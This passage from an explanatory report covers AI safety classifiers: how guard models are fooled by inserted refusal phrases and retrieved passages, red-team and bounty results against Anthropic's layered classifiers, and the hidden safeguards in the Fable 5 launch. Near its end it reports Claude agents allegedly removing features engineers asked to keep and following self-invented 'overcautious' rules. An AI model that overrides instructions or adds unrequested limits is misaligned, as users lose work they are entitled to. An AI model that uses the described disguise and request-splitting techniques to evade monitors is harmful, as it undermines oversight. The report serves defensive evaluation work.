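| Llama Guard 4-12B | 68.6 | 59.3 |

The Qwen guards, which had reasoning traces in their training data, lose less than three points, while WildGuard loses 13. The Qwen guards that read the whole text before judging had little advantage over the streaming versions, and at 4 billion parameters the streaming version scored higher. The Qwen team's timing test showed that finding the harm quickly is harder.

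The "controversial" label helped more on reasoning traces than on other responses. On the reasoning set, a 4-billion-parameter version without the label scored 77.1, while the version with it scored 82.5 in strict mode. This is possibly because reasoning traces contain many borderline passages, such as a model considering how it might answer a dangerous question, which a guard with only two labels may classify as safe.

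### Harmful answers that contain a refusal

A response can decline a request and still contain harmful information. This can happen without any attempt at deception, when a model begins to refuse and then answers anyway. In the first set of training data for HaloGuard 2.0, 7% of responses partly refused and partly complied.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the language of refusal can mislead guards that read finished responses. They added a short refusal phrase to harmful responses and left the rest unchanged, so the correct verdict was still "harmful". They repeated this with three phrases and counted a failure if at least one of them changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless:

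detection-failure rate = harmful responses whose verdict changed / all harmful responses

A harmful response counts toward the failure rate only if the guard caught it before the team added a phrase. WildGuard, for example, originally caught 190 of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest. At least one phrase changed its verdict on about 106 of those 190, so the failure rate is 38% of all 282. The remaining 84 or so, 30% of the total, stayed flagged whichever phrase the team added.

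Any added sentence might affect a guard's output, so the team also tried three sentences that weren't refusals. The team inserted the text at three positions in the response, and the table gives the results for one of those positions.

| Guard | Caught originally | Lost after a refusal phrase | Lost after another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
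| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, strict | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2-8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning-4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Refusal language had a large effect on WildGuard and the two GuardReasoner models. It affected the two Nemotron guards little more than an unrelated sentence did. In the three model families with two sizes, the smaller guard usually did worse, by six to seven points on average across positions and two test sets.

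The likely cause is the training data. Developers often collect harmful responses from models without safety training, as the Qwen team did, while many of the harmless responses are refusals by safety-trained models. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data are labeled harmless, and only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GuardReasoner's are labeled harmful. A guard can score well on such data by classifying responses that contain refusal language as safe.

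Both Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it. The developers of Aegis 2.0 had added 5,200 safe responses of more varied kinds, some of which explain a danger or suggest an alternative. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in other ways, and the developers of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard haven't disclosed how often refusals in their data are harmful.

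Mistaking the altered responses for refusals can explain only some of the guards' changed verdicts. Five of the nine guards also label whether a response is a refusal. When a phrase changed WildGuard's verdict to harmless, the refusal label changed too in 62% of cases. For Qwen3Guard-8B, this happened in only 19%. In the other cases, the phrase changed the guard's verdict on harm but not its refusal label.

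Feng and colleagues also found a partial repair that doesn't require retraining the guard. In seven of the guards, they found the internal components most involved in these errors, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, and switched them off. This cut the average failure rate on WildGuardTest from 16.4% to 3.4% and lowered average F1 by only 0.3 points. The repair also worked on other test sets and positions, but they measured it mainly with the same three phrases they had used to find the components.

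Deliberately disguising harmful output in other ways also lowers detection.

### When the verdict depends on other text

A check may need the prompt to classify a response correctly, but the prompt can also bias the result. Lenin and colleagues tested this with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. A guard gets a pair right only if it classifies both responses correctly, so a guard that used only the prompt would give both the same verdict and get every pair wrong. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 got 13.9% of pairs right, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

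An early attempt to correct the problem raised this to 88%, but the guard's average F1 on six public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. Some of the improvement on the pairs may have been false because the safe and unsafe answers came from different models, and the guard could have learned to recognize their styles. These results also suggest that a guard can do well on public test sets without analyzing responses closely. Such a guard is likely to miss a harmful answer to an innocent question, like the suggestion to steal a tiger from a zoo.

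#### Retrieved documents

Many products search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This can increase the amount of harmful output that reaches the check. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 15.9% of the harmful questions on its own and 82.9% when given a Wikipedia article containing the answer. For Phi-4-14B, the most cautious of the five models, the share rose from 10.4% to 41.0%.

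Indira Saravanan and Fraser reviewed accurate responses that the guards hadn't flagged and thought some should have been. Many of these described historical events or nonviolent crimes. Others included a statement that the explanation was for educational purposes, then went into detail. That statement may have made the guards more likely to classify the content as safe, though the study didn't test this directly.

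Adding documents to a guard's input can also change its verdict on the same response. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, collected 54,179 responses to harmful questions from eight models that were given five Wikipedia passages. Each guard judged every response twice, once with only the user's question and once with the passages as well. The passages were meant to be harmless background, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

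The passages changed the verdict in 8.4% of cases on average across three Llama Guard models and two general-purpose OpenAI models acting as guards. The team checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong and 36% from wrong to right. The passages therefore made the guards' verdicts less consistent, but probably lowered their overall accuracy by only about 2.4 percentage points.

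A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes. Random passages caused fewer changes than relevant ones for all but one of the guards, which suggests that text on the same subject is more distracting. Asking the OpenAI models to reason for longer and telling the guards about the added context each helped only a little.

Leaving the documents out would avoid this distraction, but some responses make no sense without them. If a chatbot writes "Yes, follow the steps in the second document", the check can't assess the recommended steps without that document.

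### Harm that no single response shows

A conversation can be harmful even when each response in it is harmless. Lenin and colleagues mention conversations that escalate slowly, in which each request looks acceptable by itself. A guard that reads the whole conversation may detect the escalation, but one that reads only the latest prompt and response can't.

Harmful tasks are even harder to catch when they are spread over several conversations. Suppose someone setting up a fake charity asks for a logo in one conversation, a fundraising letter in a second and a receipt template in a third. Real charities need all three, so a check that reads one conversation at a time should let each response through. Flagging them would also interrupt honest fundraisers who make the same requests.

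A better classifier can't solve this problem, because the evidence isn't in the text it reads. The operator would have to connect activity across a user's conversations, which means keeping records and deciding who may look at them. Waiting for an account to collect several flags wouldn't help, since none of the three responses would be flagged. Even a combined record might not be enough, because the fake charity's requests look the same as a real one's.

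Standard test sets can't measure this kind of miss because their labels apply to individual responses or conversations. All three charity responses would count as harmless, and a check that passed them would be scored as correct.

A check on text can also miss harm from an AI system's actions. HaloGuard 2.0, for example, doesn't check tool calls or other actions unless they appear in the response. If an assistant deletes a customer's files and then writes "Done", the guard checks only the word "Done".

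### Tests on stored text and on live output

Most of the scores in this section come from stored responses, which other models or people wrote earlier. Using stored responses makes guards easy to compare, because they can all judge the same text, and lets people label that text carefully. But the responses may not resemble what an operator's chatbot writes today. This matters most for checks that read the protected model's hidden states, because the model is processing words it might never have generated.

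Li and colleagues, who built the Kelp detector, created StreamGuardBench to address this problem. They took prompts from four safety test sets and collected responses from five text models and five models that also accept images, with one model in both groups. The benchmark has about 268,000 prompt-response pairs. Researchers can use it to test a detector on responses from the model it protects.

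The detector Kelp performed differently depending on which model it protected. When any token could trigger a flag, its F1 on responses to the WildGuard prompts ranged from 77.0 with InternLM3-8B to 83.3 with Qwen3-8B. On S-Eval, another set of prompts, its highest F1 was 95.9, with Llama-3.1-8B. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector will score the same with one chatbot as it did with another.

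Guards that read only text may also do worse on newer responses. Llama Guard 3 scored 69.5 on the stored responses in WildGuardTest, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, but 48.1 on Qwen3-8B's responses to WildGuard prompts in StreamGuardBench. The two tests used different labeling methods, so some of the gap may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

Testing a check on the chatbot's own output also lets a team measure how much harm it removes. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, 16.5% of responses were harmful without any check. The share fell to 3.1% when they substituted a standard refusal for every response that Kelp flagged at the end, and to 2.0% when they did so for every response it flagged at any token. The chatbot's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, dropped only from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10. But MT-Bench scores reveal little about false alarms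 on sensitive questions, and Kelp was trained on data from the same source as the test prompts.

StreamGuardBench is closer to live use than older test sets, but it is still a fixed collection. The team switched off random sampling, so each model gave one reproducible response to each prompt, while a deployed chatbot might answer the same prompt in many ways. The language model Kimi-K2 supplied most of the labels, which the team checked against human judgments. Each label covers a whole response, so the benchmark can't show whether a flag came before or after the harm began.

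Neither kind of test gives a check's recall on real traffic. An operator can review the responses its check flags, but the misses are among the responses it doesn't flag. If 10 in a million responses are harmful and the check catches nine of them, a reviewer who reads 100,000 unflagged responses at random has only about a 10% chance of finding the tenth. Starting with responses that scored just below the threshold would be quicker, but it would find only the harmful responses that the check almost caught.

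## How well does a layered system hold up in production?

Operators rarely rely on a single check. They put one on the prompt and another on the response, or use a lightweight check to select what a more compute-intensive one reads. Testing one check alone can't show how well the combination works, how much compute it uses or how often it interrupts real users. Anthropic has published figures on all three for Constitutional Classifiers, the checks it built to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It described the first version in early 2025 and a redesign in January 2026.

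### The 2025 system

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. Both were language models trained on examples written by other language models. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model wrote prompts and answers for each category, and the team added variety by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks. To cover a new danger, the team could edit the rules and generate new examples.

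The response classifier scored every token and stopped the stream as soon as one score passed the threshold. It learned to predict from each prefix whether the whole response would be harmful. Training first used each token's own score, then gradually switched to the highest score so far. The highest score can never fall, which matches how the check works in use, where a later low score can't restart a stopped stream.

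Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. They argue that someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed answers at many steps to make a weapon. In a rough model, they gave such a person a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a process had ten steps and the chances were independent, the person would get all ten answers about 0.6% of the time. Someone who could retry a failed step, or find the answer elsewhere, would do better.

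### What the 2025 tests measured

The best-known results from 2025 come from two versions of the system. The first was a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, a practice called red-teaming, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, though nine described one that worked on more than six.

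The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a real product.

Willison was disappointed that the contest asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought an attack that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

One report at first seemed to contain a full set of answers. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (about 95 words) after the flag. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the 2026 version, also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

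The second version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It blocked more than 95% of automatically generated attacks in testing, compared with 14% for Claude without the classifiers. The classifiers increased compute by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points.

That increase amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. With the same improved methods but rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38% figure comes from a system that had a narrower task and that the 183 participants had not attacked, so it can't be combined with the earlier red-team result.

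Anthropic then let the public attack a system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. Over a week in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. The contest was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In production, it could have updated them after the first successful attack.

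Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the prototype's red-teamers. With only Claude's own safety training, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the response classifier cut it to 0.5%. The response classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the first two layers.

### Reading the prompt and response together

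Further testing revealed two weaknesses in using separate classifiers for prompts and responses. Some attackers spread a harmful request across harmless-looking material, and the prompt classifier didn't detect it. Others got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only when read with the prompt, which the response classifier wasn't given.

These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. One attack lowered its score to 49% and another to 32.3%. Cunningham and colleagues did not find this very reassuring, because the large difference between the two scores suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced the model's capability less.

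A single exchange classifier replaced both classifiers. It checks the prompt first, then reads the response together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time, as the model writes. Disguised text is harder to get past a classifier that also processes the instructions for disguising it. A request split into pieces often becomes recognizable once the model starts combining them in its answer.

The team didn't have to train a new kind of model, since its existing prompt classifier worked well when it also received the response. But the new system cost about 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers, because every response now went through a model the size of Claude Haiku instead of a smaller model. An operator could also keep a separate response classifier as a second layer, though the team tested the exchange classifier without one.

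### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small exchange classifier reads all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger one, whose output determines whether the system refuses. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the user, so the team chose a low threshold. It forwarded the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests, along with about 10% of ordinary traffic.

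If *c*<sub>1</sub> is the cost of the first stage per exchange, *c*<sub>2</sub> the cost of the second and *e* the share of exchanges sent on, the average cost is

*c*<sub>1</sub> + *e* × *c*<sub>2</sub>

The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one. With *c*<sub>2</sub> set to 1, the total is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, less than half the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of this total, so halving its compute would cut the total by 38%, while sending on half as many exchanges would cut it by only 12%.

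The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of the saving came from having two stages. The new large classifier already used three times less compute than the old one, thanks to a newer model and more efficient software. The cascade itself therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8, less than the 2.3 estimated above.

A cascade can't catch anything that its first stage misses. If the first stage sends on 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the system catches about 93% (0.98 × 0.95), and even a perfect second stage couldn't raise that above 98%. But the second stage removes nearly all the false alarms. Out of a million exchanges, Anthropic's cascade would send about 100,000 to the large classifier and refuse about 360, so the classifier would clear more than 99.6% of those it checked.

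### Combining the probe and the classifier

Since most of the cascade's cost was in the first stage, the team replaced the small classifier with its linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe's score still counts after that. The system combines the two logits:

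final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the system refuses when the combined score is above 0, and the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2. If the classifier gives it −2, the combined score is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, and the system refuses. If the classifier gives it −3, the score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the response continues. To overrule the probe, the classifier has to be somewhat more confident that the exchange is harmless than the probe is that it is harmful.

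Averaging two checks' scores helps most when the checks make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks the team had used to test the probe, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than those of the two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone, and more than combining the two external classifiers, which costs more to run.

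The team chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks it used to measure success, so the results look slightly too good. This probably made little difference for the probe and Haiku classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well.

### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared the final system with the three earlier designs. The first row of the table is for their rebuilt version of the 2025 design. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. This threshold partly meets Willison's objection, since an attack could fail on two questions and still count as high-risk.

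| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Red-team queries | Attacks found per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

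The clearest improvement is the drop in computing power. The final system needs about 1/40 as much as the exchange classifier and 1/29 as much as the rebuilt 2025 design. In earlier tests, the 2025 design added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run Claude. If that figure still held, the final system would add less than 1%, though this is a rough estimate because the systems guarded different models.

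#### Did refusals fall?

The final system would refuse more requests than the two before it, at 500 per million compared with 380 for the exchange classifier and 360 for the two-stage cascade. The team accepted about a third more refusals in exchange for a much lower cost.

On the closest available comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the old design to 0.05% with the new one. They emphasize the drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025, which exaggerates the progress. The 0.38% was a statistically uncertain increase in refusals in a sample of conversations, measured for a system that covered only chemical weapons.

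Even these rates may not be fully comparable. Cunningham and colleagues first describe the 0.05% as the result of a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking it. But elsewhere they say all four rates come from the first week after deployment. Differences in traffic could explain some of the gap between 0.036% and 0.050%. None of the rates measures how many refusals were correct.

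#### Did the systems become harder to break?

The red-team results favor the newer systems, but testers found too few high-risk attacks to rank them. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, testers would have found an average of 1.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none almost half the time.

Even the gap between the oldest and newest systems could be luck. At the old system's rate, red-teamers would have found 3.7 high-risk attacks on average in 198,000 queries, and would have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. Combining the three newer systems gives stronger evidence of a real difference. They had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If the old and newer systems had been equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large in favor of the newer ones would have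 appeared about 4% of the time.

These calculations assume that each query has the same small, independent chance of success. But a skilled attacker may find several related weaknesses, while a beginner may send thousands of useless queries.

The tests also differed in other ways. The old system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and changed the rewards to favor more universal attacks. The new questions and the samples probably made attacks easier to develop, so those two systems may have faced a harder test.

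The time red-teamers took to find attacks doesn't clearly rank the systems. On the old system, the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 hours. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk attacks on the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average, and the only one on the final system took 30. These times are self-reported and cover only a few attacks.

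The team also used different standards for universal jailbreaks. Nobody in the bounty program got the final system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. For the two-stage cascade, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no attack got the system to answer all eight with detail similar to an unguarded model's, a much harder standard for an attacker to meet.

Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would have made the system look safer than it was. A person who spends months on an attack, or builds software to search for one, may find a jailbreak that many people working for shorter periods missed.

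Anthropic designed the systems, ran the bounty program and chose how to score the results. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, and the research organization FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of the system, but they don't report what those teams found. Those findings would be especially useful because the outside teams weren't testing their own product.

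### Other two-stage designs

The first stage of OpenAI's cascade filters by topic, while Anthropic's is designed to detect attempts to get past the safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, describes a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. A second check, which takes more compute, runs only on the content that is. Filtering by topic is simpler, but it passes on a biology student's homework as well as a dangerous request, so the second stage has more harmless material to clear. Either kind of filter can miss text whose subject is disguised.

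Google has also put probes into production, in its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the research behind them, which tested checks on prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. They didn't test checks on responses, but their cascade shows another way to divide the work. It has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
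- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt immediately.
- If the score is in between, a language model decides.

With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a prompt that the probe scores at 0.5 would go to the language model, while one scored at 0.95 would not. This saves money on the clearest cases, but nothing corrects the probe when it is confident and wrong. Anthropic's system also lets through harmful exchanges that score low, but it sends high-scoring exchanges to the second classifier, which can still clear them.

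In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. They weighted false alarms on ordinary, unrelated requests most heavily. They report that a cascade could outperform Flash at about 1/50 of its cost. That figure probably comes from a setting that sent Flash fewer prompts, since running Flash on 8% of prompts would cost about 1/12 as much as running it on all of them.

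In the same tests, probes trained on short prompts did worse on long ones, a problem that would not show up on benchmarks with only short prompts. If a probe averages its scores over a 50,000-token prompt, a harmful passage of 50 tokens supplies only 0.1% of the scores. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts with probes that use the highest scores instead. Training directly on long prompts gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

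The probe needed varied training data as well as a new design. Even then, the methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

*PGuard* describes a cascade in which the PGuard detector sends any response it flags to a second guard model, YuFeng-XGuard. Requiring both guards to agree produced fewer false alarms than using either one alone. On responses to Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, PGuard alone flagged 0.215% and YuFeng-XGuard alone would have blocked 0.144%, while the cascade flagged 0.056%, or 16 responses.

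The team calculates that this saves 99.8% of the calls to the second guard. The saving would probably be smaller in a real product, because Alpaca's instructions are unusually easy to classify. On real users' chats from WildChat, versions of PGuard for two smaller models flagged 4.4% to 5.4% of responses, which would still save about 95% of the calls. Anthropic's probe sent on a similar share in production, 5.5%.

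PGuard's developers also tested the cascade on responses to attacks. Precision rose from 95% to 100%, but recall stayed at 86.4% because the second guard never read the responses that PGuard had missed. These percentages fit a test with only 22 harmful responses, in which PGuard caught 19 and raised one false alarm. If so, the whole improvement came from the second guard correcting that false alarm. The attacks were also a fixed set that couldn't adapt to the guards.

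## What do false alarms cost the people who use the model?

Anthropic reported a 0.05% refusal rate for its redesigned weapons classifiers, which cover a narrow subject. When it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it added checks on much wider subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic wrote that these checks triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In its apps, a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user got a notice.

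Anthropic made the checks broad on purpose. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers only to vetted partners because of its skill at hacking and biology. A program's owner and a thief may use the same words to ask the model to find a flaw in the program. Anthropic also wrote that it had accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release the model quickly. Its earlier models had blocked only a small set of questions about biological weapons, but with Fable 5, most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8.

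### What users reported

The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the app switched to the weaker model. The same question got a normal answer by the time the writer's article, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, appeared. According to IlSoftware.it, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz said he had set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology.

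Programmers ran into false alarms too. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, then restored it with a new classifier. The company acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In November, Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, mentioned an independent test in which a later version handed off a request about making an application more secure.

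Such reports prove that the checks make mistakes, but they can't show how often, because people rarely post screenshots of harmless questions unless they were blocked.

The protein question also shows that it can be hard to define a false alarm. If the classifier's job was to detect biology, it worked correctly, and the fault lay in a policy that sent nearly all biology to another model. The difference won't matter to a student who wants an answer, but it affects the remedy. A classifier that got better at recognizing biology would flag this question more reliably, so only a narrower policy would let it through.

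Some observers guessed that the system also used Unutmaz's earlier conversations and profile. Anthropic hasn't published enough detail to settle that. Because its checks also cover stored memory and files, something outside the user's latest message may cause a flag.

### Sessions, requests and false alarms

The "less than 5%" figure is the share of sessions with at least one flagged request. It includes correct flags as well as false alarms. Suppose a service has 1,000 sessions of ten requests each, and the check flags 60 requests across 40 sessions. Eight of the 10,000 requests are harmful, and the check flags six of them.

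| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one flag | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| Requests flagged | 60 / 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Harmless requests flagged (false-positive rate) | 54 / 9,992 | 0.54% |
| Flags that are wrong | 54 / 60 | 90% |

All four figures describe the same check on the same traffic, so a company could truthfully advertise the second or third while a critic quotes the last just as truthfully. Fable 5's 5% and the weapons classifiers' 0.05% don't show that the checks became a hundred times as intrusive, because one figure is based on sessions and the other on traffic, and they cover different subjects.

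An average over all users also hides which users are affected. If 50 of the 1,000 sessions are about biology and all 40 flagged sessions are among them, the check interrupts 80% of the biology sessions and none of the others. A biologist would find the product nearly useless even though most users would consider it trouble-free.

### A false alarm in a 200-step task

Models such as Fable 5 can work for hours as agents, sending themselves many requests as they read files, write code and run tests. False alarms build up over these requests as they do over the tokens of a long response. The table applies the same formula to requests, again assuming that mistakes are independent.

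| False alarms per request | Ten-request chat | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 63% |

The check in the last row would interrupt "less than 5% of sessions" if every session were a ten-request chat, but it would interrupt most 200-step tasks. To interrupt fewer than 5% of those tasks, it could wrongly flag only about one request in 3,900. Anthropic's launch post doesn't say how many requests an average session contains, so nobody outside the company can convert its figure into a rate per request.

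How much a false alarm disrupts a task depends on what the program does next. If it has to start over after every flag, then with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per step, it needs an average of 345 steps to complete 200 in a row without a flag. If it can hand the flagged step to a weaker model and carry on, the task finishes on time, and the weaker model does an average of one step in 200.

False alarms can be repeated here too, for example at every step that reads a particular file. Restarting wouldn't help in that case, and fallback would give much of the task to the weaker model.

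### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 had another safeguard at launch, aimed at people who use Claude to build competing frontier models. In particular, it covered work on the systems that prepare a model's first round of training, the infrastructure for training on many machines, and the design of specialized chips. According to the original system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), the safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective at the task without switching to another model, and would "not be visible to the user."

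The card listed three ways to do this. The system could rewrite the prompt before it reached the model, add a steering vector (a list of numbers that shifts the model's hidden states to change its behavior), or apply a small set of extra trained weights. Each method changes the answer as the model produces it, so users see no stopped stream or replaced text.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) explains that the company wanted to restrict this work because it worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop the people most willing to break them.

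The argument for hiding a check is that a visible notice shows a rival lab which requests to reword. To withstand this trial and error, a visible check may have to cover a wider range of requests, and it will then catch more innocent researchers. A hidden check can be narrower. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's low estimates for the hidden safeguard as about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

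The share of requests affected was much larger within the affected organizations, though. If they each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard weakened at least 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). If they each sent ten times the average, it weakened about 3% or more.

#### The objections and the reversal

Critics objected less to the restriction than to the company's failure to tell users about it. Understanding AI reported that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Other critics in the same report feared that academic researchers benchmarking Fable 5 on machine-learning tasks might unknowingly measure the weakened version and publish a wrong result. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the practice "shockingly hostile". Users were also paying a launch price of $50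 per million output tokens for answers that the company had made worse.

Hidden checks also make false alarms harder to report, which is a drawback even for someone who accepts their purpose. Users can complain when a visible check makes a mistake, and the company then learns of the error. If the check is hidden, they conclude instead that the model is bad at the task or that their own idea was wrong. Complaints therefore can't reveal the false-positive rate, and only the company can measure it.

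Anthropic backed down on the evening of June 10, about a day after the launch. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity requests did, and apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff". The system card had described the restriction on page 13, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the documentation hadn't disclosed it. But users still couldn't tell from this general disclosure whether a particular answer had been weakened.

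The visible version also raises false alarms. Anthropic tells developers that ordinary machine-learning work can trigger it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026). When it blocks a request, the developer now at least receives a category, "frontier_llm", and can take the work elsewhere.

#### The accusations of November 2026

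In late November, developers began to claim that Claude was sabotaging their work. One developer of image models said Claude had ignored his instructions and slowed his training runs. The head of a dating startup published logs in which Claude's agents removed members' skin-tone preferences from a matching system, although the engineers had asked to keep them.

Neither case is evidence of an output check. An Anthropic employee, Edwin Arbus, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work and blamed "overcaution", in which the model follows rules it has made up during a long task. iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also seen this in its own work, including with Claude Opus 5.5, which lacked the latest training changes.

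The accusers' evidence was also weaker than it first looked. The startup's founder had asked a rival model whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading question. A person he invited to check the logs pointed out that Claude had told an engineer about the removal. Arbus said the image-model comparison was unfair because the rival model had started from Claude's work.

Still, the two days of hidden safeguards in June made the denial harder to believe. Arbus had to confirm them in the same post, and one critic cited them when calling for independent audits. Anthropic could show that a particular log had an innocent explanation, but users could not check whether anything was hidden in the rest.

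A poor result can also have other explanations. Anthropic said that it trained Fable 5.2, its November model, in a way that limits some abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems. This limit produces no flag. iXBT reports that Mythos 5.2, which shares Fable 5.2's underlying model, gave up without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open research problems. On programming tasks, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. A program that counts only the classifier's refusals would miss all of these failures.

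### Retuning the checks

Anthropic has responded to Fable 5's false alarms mainly by narrowing the checks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Users would see far fewer fallbacks on everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means, and on basic biology for students.

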